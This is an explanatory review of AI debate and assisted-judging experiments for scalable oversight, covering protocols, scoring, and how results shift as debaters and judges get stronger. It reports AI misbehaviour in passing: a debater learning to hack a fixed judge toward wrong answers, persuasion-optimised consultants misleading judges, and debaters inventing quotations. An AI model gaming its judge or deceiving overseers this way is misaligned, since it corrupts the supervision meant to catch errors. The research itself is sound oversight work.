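# How the Results of AI Debate and Assisted-Judging Experiments Change as Models Grow Stronger

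## What do these experiments measure, and what does "stronger" mean in them?

Scalable oversight is the branch of AI safety research concerned with keeping supervision accurate when an AI system is more capable than its supervisor. Developers train AI systems largely by having a person or another AI score their answers, then moving the system towards answers that score well. This works only while the judge can tell good answers from bad ones, which becomes harder when the judge could not reliably have produced the answers itself. If the judge can't tell the difference, an answer that merely looks right scores as well as one that is right. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, think AI development could naturally take this form, with a previous-generation model acting as judge in the training of its stronger successor.

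One family of remedies gives the judge help from other AIs. The best known is debate, which *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed when language models could barely hold a conversation. Experiments since then have had mixed results on whether debate helps, and the models used in them have changed greatly. Each result might therefore have been different with weaker or stronger models. This is hard to settle because "stronger" can apply to several participants at once, and whether debate "helps" depends on what it is compared with.

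### One question under four protocols

Irving and colleagues explain debate with the example of a traveller who asks two AIs where to go on holiday. One answers Alaska and the other answers Bali. The traveller, who is the judge, leans towards Bali because it sounds warmer. Alaska's advocate objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time, and Bali's advocate replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. If Alaska's advocate has no answer, Bali wins. The game is zero-sum, so whatever raises one debater's chance of winning lowers the other's by the same amount. The debaters pursue a single line of dispute instead of listing every consideration for and against each place. If both are good at picking the line that serves them best, its outcome is also evidence about all the lines they did not pursue. The traveller can judge the debate without knowing anything about passport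 offices, as long as they can follow the exchange.

Suppose that Bali is the better choice. In consultancy, the traveller hears from one AI, assigned by coin toss to defend one of the destinations. Half the time it argues for Alaska, mentioning the passport but leaving out the expedited service. The traveller can question it but has no opponent to rely on. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues introduced consultancy in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) as a comparison for debate, intending it as a worst case of reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard technique in which people rate a model's outputs and training favours the highly rated ones. Raters who cannot tell true from false will teach a model to sound truthful, and the coin toss deliberately produces that dishonest case.

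In open consultancy, the AI chooses which destination to argue for instead of being assigned one by coin toss. A capable, honest AI will usually choose Bali, so the traveller does well by agreeing with it. But when it chooses Alaska by mistake, the traveller hears only arguments for Alaska.

In critique assistance, one AI (the proposer) recommends Alaska because of the passport, and a critic examines the recommendation and mentions the expedited service. The traveller then decides whether to accept the recommendation, without having to compare it with a rival destination. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), the critic is free to agree with the proposer, and the shortest version consists of an answer, a critique and a verdict. Irving and colleagues had already presented critique as a step towards debate. An answer can have flaws too subtle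 for a judge to notice, and an alleged flaw can itself be mistaken, so the parties keep responding to each other until they reach something the judge can check.

Most debate experiments assign both sides in advance, so a debater may have to defend an answer it would not have given. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) includes an "open debate" in which one debater defends the answer it would have given and its opponent defends the other. Newer experiments usually have both newer models and a different rule for who defends which answer, so differences in results across years may not be due to the models alone.

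### Compared with what?

The simplest comparison is with the direct-answer baseline, in which the judge answers without hearing any AI argument. An experimenter who reports that debate helps may mean that it beats this baseline, or only that it beats consultancy. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, asked language-model judges two-choice questions about stories that the judges could not read. The judges were right 48% of the time alone, 54% with a consultant and 76% with a debate. A judge given the full story was right 92.5% of the time. Debate therefore raised accuracy by 28 points over the judge alone and 22 points over consultancy, but left it about 17 points below that of a judge with the text. Quanta Magazine compared the 76% with 54% in "debate-free tests", which is the consultancy score, but a reader could easily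 take it for the score of a judge working alone.

Consultancy is an easy baseline to beat, as Kenton, Siegel and colleagues acknowledge. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) argue in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* that beating it shows roughly that hearing both sides is better than hearing only one side, which is wrong half the time. They consider the unaided judge easy to beat too, most obviously when the debaters have a text that the judge lacks, because almost any quotation from it then helps the judge.

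Open consultancy has the opposite problem. In a small test by Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose to argue for the correct answer on more than 90% of a sample of grade-school mathematics problems. A judge who always believed the consultant would have scored above 90% without exercising any oversight. A high score here largely measures how truthful present models are, and a better model raises it even if the judge learns nothing. The informative figure is therefore the judge's accuracy on the cases where the consultant chose wrongly, which Kenton, Siegel and colleagues report separately.

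The direct-answer baseline also needs care when the judge's job is to mark a single proposed answer right or wrong, because asking the judge to solve the problem from scratch tests a different skill. Elasky and colleagues therefore use the judge's own solving rate to measure how hard the task is. Their nearest equivalent of an unaided verdict is the judge's verdict after seeing only the problem and the proposed answer. A stronger judge scores better alone on either baseline, so the benefit of debate can shrink even when the debates are as good as before.

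### What can be made stronger

A more capable proposer makes fewer mistakes, though the ones that remain may be harder to find, and a more capable critic finds more of the mistakes. In many experiments the proposer and critic are the same model under different instructions, so upgrading the model improves both. Irving and colleagues wanted the two sides evenly matched because a debater much stronger than its opponent may be able to tell lies that the opponent cannot refute.

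The judge can improve as well, which also narrows the gap between judge and debaters. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues kept Gemini 1.5 Pro as the debater in their main experiments and varied the judge, from the small Gemma 7B up to Gemini 1.5 Pro itself, where there was no gap left. If results change across these judges, the cause could be either the better judge or the smaller gap. The gap can also open during an experiment. In the training runs of Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, the judge model could solve about 66% of the mathematics problems on its own, and the model in training began slightly below that level and soon passed it.

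No single number captures the gap between debater and judge, either. In the five pairings that Elasky and colleagues tested, the debater's solving rate was higher than the judge's by between 8.5 percentage points (two Qwen models on programming problems) and 50 (Gemini 3.1 Pro against Gemini 3 Flash on abstract puzzles). But a critic has to tell right answers from wrong ones, and a model can be better or worse at that than you would expect from its solving rate, so Elasky and colleagues measured this ability separately.

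Finally, experimenters can push the same model harder to win. The easier method is best-of-N, which samples N arguments and keeps the one that scores highest. Khan and colleagues drew up to 16 and had another model pick the most persuasive. The more demanding method is to train the debaters on the judge's verdicts, as Kenton, Janzer and colleagues did. Best-of-N can only select from what the model already produces. If a trick turns up in 1% of samples, the chance it appears at least once among 16 is 1 − 0.99^16, or about 15%. Training doesn't have this limit, because each success makes the trick more common in the next round. An experiment that used best-of-N may therefore have missed behaviour, good or bad, that the same model would show after training.

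### Two kinds of gap

Debaters can have an advantage over the judge in information or in ability. In 2018 no model could out-argue a person, so Irving and colleagues suggested giving the debaters more information than the judge instead. In their demonstration, two programs saw a whole image of a handwritten digit and took turns revealing pixels to a judge, one claiming the true digit and the other a false one. The judge identified 59.4% of digits from six random pixels, but picked the true claim 88.9% of the time when the two programs chose the six pixels.

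Later experimenters kept the idea but used a text instead of a picture. In the study by Michael and colleagues, the debaters had read a science-fiction story about 28,000 characters long, and in each round they could show the judge verified quotations totalling at most 1.8% of it. In this hidden-text setting, the judge is like a traveller who cannot open the passport office's website while both advocates can. One well-chosen quotation may completely remove the judge's disadvantage, if the judge reads as well as the debaters do.

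In the visible-evidence setting, the traveller has every page and timetable but still cannot work out which trip is feasible. Quoting more text does not help, so a debater has to break the problem into steps that the judge can check, which is a harder test for both debater and judge. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues add a gap in tools by giving the debaters a calculator and the judge none. When text is hidden from the judge, a judge identical to the debaters remains at a disadvantage however good the models get. But a gap in ability depends entirely on which models the experimenter pairs, and one that existed in 2024 may disappear when someone repeats the experiment with a newer judge.

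### How the experiments keep score

Judge accuracy is the share of cases in which the verdict matches the known correct answer. It works well when one of two options is right and each is equally likely, but it is misleading when most proposed answers are correct. If 80 of 100 answers are right, a judge who approves everything is 80% accurate. A second judge who approves 65 of the 80 right answers and rejects 15 of the 20 wrong ones is also 80% accurate, but only the second judge has caught any mistakes.

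Macro-F1, the main measure in Elasky and colleagues, distinguishes the two judges. It is the plain average of two F1 scores, one for each kind of verdict. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. For the "wrong" verdict, precision is the share of answers judged wrong that were wrong, and recall is the share of wrong answers that were judged wrong. The judge who approves everything gets 0.89 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones, an average of 0.44. The discriminating judge gets 0.87 and 0.60, an average of 0.73.

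Persuasiveness is how often a debater wins the verdict, whatever the truth. Khan and colleagues measure it by letting two debaters argue each question twice with the sides swapped, so that neither profits from the easier answer. To place many debaters on one scale they use Elo ratings, which come from chess. The difference between two ratings, the gap, gives the stronger player's expected share of wins:

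P(win) = 1/(1 + 10^(−gap/400))

A debater rated 100 points above its opponent has a predicted win rate of 1/(1 + 10^(−0.25)), or about 64%. The predicted rate rises to 76% for a gap of 200 points and 91%, or odds of ten to one, for a gap of 400. Dividing the gap by 400 is an arbitrary convention from chess. Only differences between ratings matter, since adding 100 points to everyone's rating changes no prediction. A debater's rating applies only to the judge whose decisions produced it.

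A high rating is not evidence of honesty, so Khan and colleagues rate each debater twice, once when it defends correct answers and once when it defends incorrect ones. When a model debates a copy of itself, the difference between its two ratings predicts judge accuracy by the same formula. If the model's rating is 100 points higher when it defends correct answers, the judge should be right 64% of the time, and if it is 200 points higher, 76% of the time. For oversight, it matters whether this difference widens as debaters improve, and in their hidden-text experiments it did.

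### Trend, threshold and reversal

A benefit may rise steadily with model strength, or it may appear only once models reach some minimum strength. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) combines both shapes in a single curve relating skill at a particular game to general ability. Skill is flat while the player is too weak to play at all, then rises in a straight line, then is flat again once further ability brings no improvement. Programs that language models wrote for a simple counting game roughly followed this curve. Testing only a few models can therefore mislead. Someone who tests three models from the lower plateau will find that strength makes no difference, and someone who tests one model on the plateau and one above it cannot tell a threshold from a steady trend. Julian Michael described the results of Khan and colleagues to Quanta Magazine as a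 threshold effect, a matter of getting models "good enough at debating that you could start to see some results".

The remaining possibility is that the effect reverses and help turns into harm. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) offers the intuition that whether debate helps or harms could depend on the judge's ability. Debate would amplify what the judge brings to it, so a judge above some level of ability would reason better, while debaters would learn to exploit the biases of a judge below that level.

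Michael and colleagues compared skilled human debaters with GPT-4 and found evidence that greater skill made debate more accurate and consultancy less accurate. Debate's lead over consultancy can therefore grow just because consultants have become better at misleading people, even if debate itself has not improved. Comparing debate with the direct-answer baseline as well helps avoid mistaking that for progress.

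### A claim about skilled players

The central claim behind these experiments, from the 2018 proposal, is that in debate "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues said that whether this is true in any particular setting is an empirical question, and supported the claim with an analogy from complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require. In the analogy, the human judge is replaced by a procedure limited to polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the question. Alone, this procedure can solve the problems in the class P. If a single AI can give it an answer with supporting evidence to check, it can solve those in NP. If two perfect players argue before it for a polynomial number of turns, it can solve any problem in PSPACE, which includes perfect play at many board games.

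For example, Alice states how many primes there are below a million and how many of them are in the lower half of the range. If her total is false, her count for at least one half must also be false, and Bob says which. They repeat this with the half he picks, and after about twenty steps they disagree only about whether a single number is prime. The judge has to do only some subtraction and one primality check, but this catches Alice's lie only because Bob knows at every step which half is wrong.

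That demands a lot of the honest side. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) note that the original theory let the honest player compute for an exponential number of steps. They design protocols in which the honest player needs only a polynomial number, even against a dishonest player with exponentially many. A further worry about very strong debaters is that the honest side may not always be able to find the flaw in a sufficiently tangled argument.

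The hope in 2018 was therefore about the best available strategy, and unskilled debaters reveal little about that. If Bali's advocate has never heard of expedited passports, Alaska wins, and the experimenter records a failure of debate that a better advocate would have prevented. Unskilled debaters can also make debate look better than it is. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* warns that an experiment with randomly chosen debaters might show honesty winning only because none of them had practised lying.

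## Why did the first experiments find that debate did not help?

The hope in 2018 was that debate would work with skilled debaters, but language models were not yet skilled in 2022. They handled long texts badly and argued about them poorly, so a group centred on New York University paid people to write the arguments when it tested debate on a realistic reading task. This gave debate a better chance than any model of the time could have, but the arguments did not help the judges. A year later, some of the same researchers tried again with questions from the same collection, and this time debate did help the judges.

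### Paid writers and a ninety-second limit

The collection, QuALITY, consists of multiple-choice questions about long passages, most of them science-fiction stories of around 5,000 words. For *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) kept the right answer to each question and one tempting wrong answer, and hired 14 experienced freelance writers to argue for them. Each argument could be up to 500 characters long and came with one to three quotations from the passage. Writers earned a bonus each time a judge chose their answer, and the bonus was five times as large for wrong answers, which are harder to defend.

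The judges were 194 workers from the crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk. They had 90 seconds with the whole passage, too little to read it but enough to search it. Some saw only the passage, some also saw the writers' quotations, and some saw the passage, the quotations and the arguments. The researchers had picked each wrong answer because it had fooled earlier readers who were short of time, because readers with unlimited time had called it the most tempting, or for both reasons. Judges' accuracy varied slightly with the reason.

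| Why the wrong answer qualified | Passage only | With quotations | With quotations and arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both reasons | 68.0% | 73.3% | 71.7% |
| Fooled hurried readers | 70.2% | 74.0% | 71.2% |
| Most tempting to unhurried readers | 62.5% | 72.3% | 67.7% |

Quotations helped judges on all three kinds of question, but adding the arguments removed part of the gain. Lack of time does not explain this well. Judges with arguments typically answered after 57 seconds, and changing the limit between 60, 90 and 120 seconds made almost no difference in pilot runs. Of the 91 judges who answered a survey, 21 said they had ignored the arguments from the start or given up on them after being misled.

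Parrish and colleagues suspected that the format was the problem, because the two writers had worked independently and neither had pointed out the flaws in the other's case. In their follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues hired writers to attack the existing arguments. They also chose better judges, keeping the best 16 of 32 freelancers from a pilot. Judges had up to five minutes for each of two judgments, one before the counter-arguments and one after.

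These judges were right 74.8% of the time with the passage and quotations alone, 72.8% with the opening arguments, and 72.2% with the counter-arguments as well. They could also abstain, and did so in about 7% or 8% of cases. When the researchers made abstaining more profitable, the share of wrong answers fell to between 13% and 14%, with or without arguments. None of the differences between judges with and without arguments was statistically significant.

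The arguments were not obviously bad either. Team members rated a sample of them above 7 out of 10 on average, where 10 meant the best argument anyone could have made from the passage. Between 85% and 90% of the counter-arguments clearly addressed the argument they opposed. However, the raters noticed that some questions, such as those about a story's mood, were arguable, with one answer merely better than the other.

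### Hidden stories and a university debate team

Michael and colleagues did not let the judge read the story at all. Their 19 participants, 12 of them undergraduates from the university's debate team, served as both debaters and judges. Two debaters wrote opening statements without seeing each other's and then took turns. The judge could question them. After every round, the judge gave a probability for each answer and either ended the debate or accepted a small penalty to hear more.

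Judges were right in 84% of 154 human debates and 74% of 96 human consultancies, a significant difference. When GPT-4 argued instead of people, judges were right in 78% of 87 debates and 80% of 76 consultancies. An experiment that used only GPT-4 would therefore have shown no benefit from adding an opponent.

Much of the difference arose because GPT-4 lied badly. Human consultants assigned the wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time, compared with 13% for GPT-4. Judges were less accurate when GPT-4 defended the right answer (74%) than when it defended the wrong one (87%), perhaps because a bungled lie revealed the right answer, while an honest argument gave no equally clear signal. GPT-4 was also a weak debater. In its debates, 35% of the quoted material was repeated, compared with 3% in debates between people.

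Michael and colleagues inferred that skill helps debate but hurts consultancy, partly because of the mistakes judges made. In 46% of the human debates that judges got wrong, the honest debater had left out important evidence, which a more skilled debater would presumably have used. In 52% of the human consultancies that judges got wrong, the judge had failed to get key evidence out of a dishonest consultant, and a more skilled consultant would hide that evidence even better.

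The accuracy figures are weaker evidence. The rise in debate accuracy from 78% to 84% is only slightly larger than its standard error, and the fall in consultancy accuracy from 80% to 74% is no larger than its standard error. People and GPT-4 also differ in more than skill. Michael and colleagues point out that GPT-4 was trained to be helpful and honest, so its poor performance at deception may partly reflect that training.

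The study had no group of unaided judges, but judges' opening guesses were close to 50% in nearly all debates, so 50% is a reasonable estimate of unaided accuracy. By that standard, even GPT-4's debates raised accuracy a good deal, but they also left judges overconfident. The study's scoring rule penalises confident mistakes and deducts points for extra rounds. Under that rule, judges of GPT-4's debates would have scored better by giving each answer a 50% chance at the start.

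### Opening statements from Claude 2

Anthropic had meanwhile been trying debates between its own models, but early attempts failed because the models did not engage with their opponents and could not stay coherent over several rounds. Radhakrishnan (2023), in *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, therefore cut the debate to one round. Two copies of Claude 2 each wrote an opening statement without seeing the other's. The judge, also a version of Claude 2, could not see the passage, but software checked every quotation against it and marked the quotation verified or unverified.

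Radhakrishnan then trained both the debater and the judge. The debater's reward depended on how strongly the judge favoured its answer, while the judge learned from the correct answers. On 500 questions held back from training, the judge's accuracy rose from 73.1% to 77.7%, averaged over weaker and stronger debaters. A "blind" judge, which saw the question without any arguments, stayed at about 67% despite training on the same questions. So the trained judge had become better at reading debates, and had not just learned what right answers tend to look like.

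Training the debaters had a less clear effect. Training and best-of-N sampling each raised the debaters' Elo ratings, and combining the two raised them further. But in debates between evenly matched debaters, the judge was not noticeably more accurate when both were strong than when both were weak. Radhakrishnan thought that models of that generation were probably not capable enough for a trend to appear. The experiment cannot show whether this is correct, because every model in it came from Claude 2 and it did not compare models of different sizes.

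Training also produced an early case of judge hacking. In initial runs with a fixed judge, the debater learned to sway the judge toward a wrong answer by conceding at the start that the right one "might appear to be correct" at first glance. This stopped working when the judge was trained too.

### Were the debaters too weak?

In early 2024 Khan and colleagues reported a large benefit from debates between copies of GPT-4-Turbo, a newer model than those in the 2023 experiments. Debate may have failed in 2022 because the debaters were too weak, and succeeded later because models had improved. In *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk looking back on this work, Michael (2024) recommends debate for hard tasks "once the models are strong enough for this to matter". A later progress report, *Research Update RL on Debate Games Shows Proposal Accuracy*, also says that most published experiments with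 language models used old, "weak" ones.

The null results of 2022 came from two studies by Parrish and colleagues in which people, not language models, wrote every argument. Quanta Magazine describes an unnamed 2022 study in which AI-written arguments failed to help people with a difficult multiple-choice test. If this was one of the Parrish studies, the description is wrong. Human debaters produced a null result in 2022 but a positive one in 2023.

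The freelance writers may well have been weaker debaters than a university debate team, but they were probably not weaker than Claude 2, which could not sustain a second round. Judges who read Claude 2's opening statements still did better than judges who read nothing, so the writers' lack of skill probably doesn't explain why their debates did not help.

Even GPT-4's failure to do better in debate than in consultancy may have had little to do with the model. Michael and colleagues used gpt-4-32k and wondered whether better prompts would have made it perform more skilfully. A few months later, Khan and colleagues used nominally the same model in their first trial with human judges, without best-of-N or any other optimisation, and debate beat consultancy. Their prompts, judges and rules were different from the earlier experiment's. A small replication, *Replicating Increased Truthfulness with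 AI Debate*, also found that debate helped, using debaters that had not been optimised to persuade.

Debater strength still matters when judges cannot see the text. Human judges were less accurate when Khan and colleagues replaced GPT-4-Turbo with weaker models. But debater strength cannot explain why skilled people failed to help judges in 2022 and Claude 2 succeeded a year later.

### What else changed

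Several parts of the design changed along with the debaters.

| Study | Who argued | What the judge saw of the text | Rounds | Compared with | Accuracy with debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, single-turn | Freelance writers | All of it, for 90 seconds | 1 | Passage and quotations | 2 to 5 points lower |
| Parrish and colleagues, two-turn | Freelance writers | All of it, for up to 5 minutes per judgment | 2 | Passage and quotations | 2 to 3 points lower, not significant |
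| Michael and colleagues | People | Quotations | 2.7 on average | Consultancy | 10 points higher |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | Quotations | 3.8 on average | Consultancy | 2 points lower, not significant |
| Radhakrishnan | Claude 2 | Quotations | 1 | Judge without arguments | 6 points higher, 11 after training |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | Quotations | 3 | Judge without arguments | 28 points higher |

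Michael and colleagues offered three reasons why they had succeeded where the earlier studies had not. Their debates had no fixed end, so a debater always had to fear another rebuttal. Their judges could ask questions. The story was also hidden from the judges, so they had to rely on the debaters.

The small number of rounds seems unlikely to be the main reason the first experiments found no benefit. Parrish and colleagues saw no improvement from adding a second round, and Radhakrishnan got a benefit from a single round. Khan and colleagues varied the number from one to six with everything else fixed, and their AI judges did best after one or two. Arnesen and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, found judges equally accurate on one-turn and two-turn debates. People may need more rounds than AI judges do. Michael and colleagues'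 judges had stopped after one round in a quarter of the human debates they got wrong, but this is weak evidence without knowing how often judges who stopped that early were right.

When Khan and colleagues tested whether asking questions helps, human judges who could question the debaters were exactly as accurate as those who read a finished transcript. The length of the arguments also seems not to matter much. In trials with human judges, they tried arguments of 80 to 110 words, about as long as those used in 2022, and of 300 to 350 words. Accuracy in debates stayed between 86% and 92% across all the trials, though each used different questions.

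Judge training does help. It added between four and five points in Radhakrishnan's figures, which isolate the effect fairly well because only the judge changed and the debaters stayed the same. But the judge was already six points ahead of its blind counterpart before this training. The crowdworkers of 2022 also improved by about four points with practice, whether or not they saw arguments.

Judges already had checked quotations in 2022. The writers selected them by highlighting passages in the story, and a judge could click on one to see it in context, so nobody could invent one. Judges depended on quotations more once they could no longer search the story.

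The comparison also changed, which explains more of the disagreement than it might seem to. Parrish and colleagues tested what arguments add for a judge who already has the quotations, whereas later experimenters treated the quotations as part of the debate. By the later standard, debate helped slightly in the 2022 experiment, where accuracy was one to five points higher with quotations and arguments together than with the passage alone.

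In Khan and colleagues' hidden-text debates, the AI judge was much more accurate when the debaters could only quote than when they could also argue. Accuracy was lowest when they could argue but not quote, since it was easier to lie. Free argument therefore lowered accuracy in both the famous positive result and the null one, although the debaters and judges were quite different. By the measure used in 2022, Khan and colleagues would have reported that arguments do harm. Opponents still chose the quotations, so this is not evidence against having opponents, but it suggests that much of the benefit in the hidden-text setting comes from evidence that a debater cannot fake. Of the human judges Khan and colleagues surveyed, 81% said they relied mainly on quotations.

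Hiding the text from judges is the best remaining explanation for the change between 2022 and 2023, but none of these studies isolates its effect. To do so, a study would have to show the same arguments to some judges with the passage and to others without it. Parrish and colleagues came close in the pilot for their two-turn study, where judges answered from the arguments or quotations alone before they saw the passage. But they used the pilot to select judges and set the time limit, and published no accuracy figures from it.

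## Do more persuasive debaters make judges more accurate?

A judge who cannot see the text has something to gain from a debate, but might not gain more from better debaters, because they are better at defending false answers as well as true ones. Khan and colleagues tested which improvement affects judges more by making the debaters better at winning while keeping the task, the rules and the judge the same. They never rewarded debaters for being truthful. Judges still became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, but less accurate when consultants became more persuasive.

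### Hidden stories and verified quotations

Khan and colleagues took their questions from QuALITY, the collection used in the earlier experiments. They kept only questions that every reader with unlimited time answered correctly and that fewer than half of hurried readers did. They paired each right answer with the most tempting wrong one. The debaters read the story and argued for three rounds, each writing about 100 words per round without seeing their opponent's argument for that round. Software checked their quotations, as in Radhakrishnan's experiment.

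With its first instructions, the AI judge accepted invented quotations as readily as real ones, so the researchers told it explicitly to trust only verified ones. It also favored longer arguments, so they limited arguments to between 70 and 150 words. Its verdict could depend on which answer came first, so they had it judge every debate twice, swapping the order the second time.

With GPT-4-Turbo as debater and consultant, using best-of-16 sampling, judges reached these accuracies:

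| Judge | Alone | With consultancy | With debate | With the story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% | 92.5% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% | 89% |

The language model's scores come from only 47 questions, but debate also beat consultancy on a set of 400, where it closed about 60% of the gap between a judge with no help and a judge who could read the story. The human judges were 21 paid annotators, who gave 953 verdicts in the main test. The human judges' 60% score comes from a different batch of questions, because nobody could fairly judge the same question twice. The 89% comes from other readers on a broader set of hard questions, so the ceiling for these questions is probably higher.

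### Twenty debaters

To get debaters with a wide range of skill, Khan and colleagues started with GPT-4-Turbo, Claude 2.1, Claude 1.3 and GPT-3.5-Turbo, and strengthened most of them with two methods. In best-of-N, the debater wrote up to 32 versions of an argument, and a scoring model picked the one it rated most likely to convince a judge when set beside a stock reply from the opponent. In critique-and-refinement, another model, which was given the story, wrote up to 16 criticisms of a draft. The scoring model picked the one it rated most helpful, and the debater used it to rewrite the draft. The scoring model was given neither the story nor the correct answer, so it could select only for persuasiveness.

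Khan and colleagues combined these methods in different ways to make 20 debaters, which met in a tournament of 40 pairings. Each pair argued 291 questions from both sides, with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, and the results determined each debater's Elo rating. Every debater then argued against a copy of itself on 400 other questions, and the researchers recorded how often the judge was right. Because the questions were different, one lucky set couldn't raise both a debater's rating and its judge's accuracy. Judge accuracy rose with debater rating, and the correlation was strong.

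Developers can calculate debaters' Elo ratings without knowing the correct answers. If judges are also more accurate with higher-rated debaters in other settings, developers could improve debaters on questions that nobody can answer and still expect judges to become more accurate.

### Why winning and accuracy rose together

The explanation lies in the separate ratings that Khan and colleagues gave each debater for defending right answers (call this R) and wrong ones (W). With the R of the honest debater and the W of its opponent, the Elo formula becomes:

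P(judge is right) = 1/(1 + 10^((W − R)/400))

When a model debates a copy of itself, both ratings belong to the same model, so better models make judges more accurate only if R rises faster than W. If R and W rose equally, the gains would cancel out and judges would be no more accurate with excellent debaters than with poor ones.

A hypothetical weak debater has ratings of 30 for defending right answers and −30 for defending wrong ones. When it debates itself, the 60-point difference means the judge is right 1/(1 + 10^(−0.15)), or 59%, of the time. A hypothetical strong debater with ratings of 240 and 60 is 90 points better than the weak one at defending wrong answers, but 210 points better at defending right ones. The difference between its own ratings is therefore 180 points, and the judge is right 74% of the time.

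The benefit depends on both sides being equally strong. If the strong debater defends the wrong answer against the weak one, the judge is right 46% of the time, which is below chance. If they swap answers, the judge is right 83% of the time. The formula supports Irving and colleagues' concern about unequal debaters.

In the tournament, models had higher ratings when they defended correct answers than when they defended wrong ones, and the difference was larger for models with higher overall ratings. This held for all three judge models that Khan and colleagues used.

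The debaters' use of quotations suggests why the honest side gained more. Stronger debaters used longer quotations and more verified ones, while weaker debaters more often repeated quotations or made them up. A story usually contains better evidence for what happened in it than for what did not, so skill in searching it probably helps the honest debater more.

Human judges' mistakes fit this explanation. In 67% of the debates that people judged wrongly, the honest debater had chosen its quotations badly, often missing one that would have settled the question. In 26% it had not properly answered its opponent, and in 25% the judge had overlooked something important. A single debate could have several of these faults. Khan and colleagues concluded that the debaters limited accuracy more than the judges did. If so, better debaters should improve accuracy further.

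### How little skill is enough?

A weak debater can help a judge who would otherwise be guessing, but may not help a more accurate one. The AI judge was right 48% of the time alone, so by the formula, any model that argues slightly better for right answers than for wrong ones should improve its accuracy. Human judges were right 60% of the time alone, so that advantage would have to be about 70 points to help them.

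Khan and colleagues also tested human judges with two debaters rated lower than GPT-4-Turbo with best-of-16, which had a rating of 141. These were Claude 2.1 with best-of-4 (rated 79) and GPT-3.5-Turbo with best-of-16 (rated −60). Judges were significantly less accurate with either of them than with GPT-4-Turbo. These results can be compared only loosely with those of people judging alone, because the questions were different.

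Human judges did about equally well with the two weaker debaters, although the debaters' ratings were 139 points apart. GPT-4-Turbo was rated only 62 points above Claude 2.1, yet people did clearly better with GPT-4-Turbo. The ratings came from AI judges, so people evidently respond to different things than AI judges do.

For human judges, then, the evidence looks more like a single jump in accuracy than a steady rise. Accuracy also changed little across the preliminary trials, although the debaters ranged from unoptimised GPT-4 to GPT-4-Turbo with several rounds of selection. Each trial used different questions, which could hide an improvement of a few percentage points. But the evidence that selecting more persuasive arguments helps judges comes mainly from AI judges.

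### Stronger judges

The researchers also gave the tournament transcripts to two weaker judges, so only the judge changed. The table shows how often each judge picked the first-named debater as the winner.

| Pairing | GPT-4-Turbo as judge | Claude 2.1 as judge | GPT-3.5-Turbo as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo (best of 32) against GPT-3.5-Turbo (best of 8) | 82% | 75% | 70% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo (best of 16) against GPT-3.5-Turbo (one sample) | 77% | 73% | 64% |
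| Claude 2.1 (one sample) against GPT-3.5-Turbo (best of 16) | 58% | 50% | 47% |
| GPT-4-Turbo (best of 16) against GPT-4-Turbo (best of 8) | 50% | 51% | 51% |

Accuracy rose with debater skill for all three judges, and GPT-4-Turbo was the most accurate at every skill level. When the debaters differed greatly in skill, the two weaker judges were less able to tell them apart. An experiment with only GPT-3.5-Turbo as judge would have found the same trend but a smaller benefit from debate. With consultancy, accuracy hardly improved when the judge was better.

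Other ways of helping the judge had similar effects. Taking a majority vote over several GPT-4-Turbo verdicts raised accuracy by 4 points in debate but slightly lowered it in consultancy. Showing GPT-4-Turbo a few past debates with their correct answers raised its accuracy by up to 6 points, but the same examples did not help GPT-3.5-Turbo.

Human judges also knew better than the AI judge when they might be wrong. When the researchers discarded human debate verdicts given with less than 75% confidence, 65% of the questions remained, and the verdicts on those were 94% accurate. Pooling six people's verdicts, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy to as much as 98%. The AI judge was overconfident. It sometimes stayed more than 98% confident even as it reversed its verdict because the answers had swapped places.

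### Why better consultants misled the judge

When Khan and colleagues used the same selection methods on consultants, those defending wrong answers gained more than those defending right ones. They suggest that training on human feedback had already made the models good at arguing for true answers and poor at arguing for false ones. Honest consultants therefore had little left to gain, while best-of-N let dishonest consultants try more deceptive approaches.

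The models' tendency to concede supports this explanation. When assigned a wrong answer, they often admitted that the other answer was right, even after being told not to. Giving the dishonest side tips on deception raised judge accuracy, because it made debaters more likely to admit that they were defending the wrong answer. Concessions are unpersuasive, so selecting the most persuasive of 16 arguments would presumably discard them. This would help the dishonest side most, since it made most of the concessions.

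Dishonest debaters in the tournament had the same opportunity to improve, but their opponents could quote any evidence they left out. In consultancy, the judge has to get that evidence from the consultant. Human judges had failed to get it in 74% of the consultancies they judged wrongly.

Part of the decline also follows from arithmetic. Suppose a judge believes honest consultants with probability c and dishonest ones with probability w. If half the consultants are honest, the judge's accuracy is (c + 1 − w)/2. If consultants are so persuasive that the judge always believes them, c and w both equal 1 and accuracy falls to 50%. Khan and colleagues added this point when fitting their trend line. This limit doesn't apply to debate, because the judge cannot believe both sides at once.

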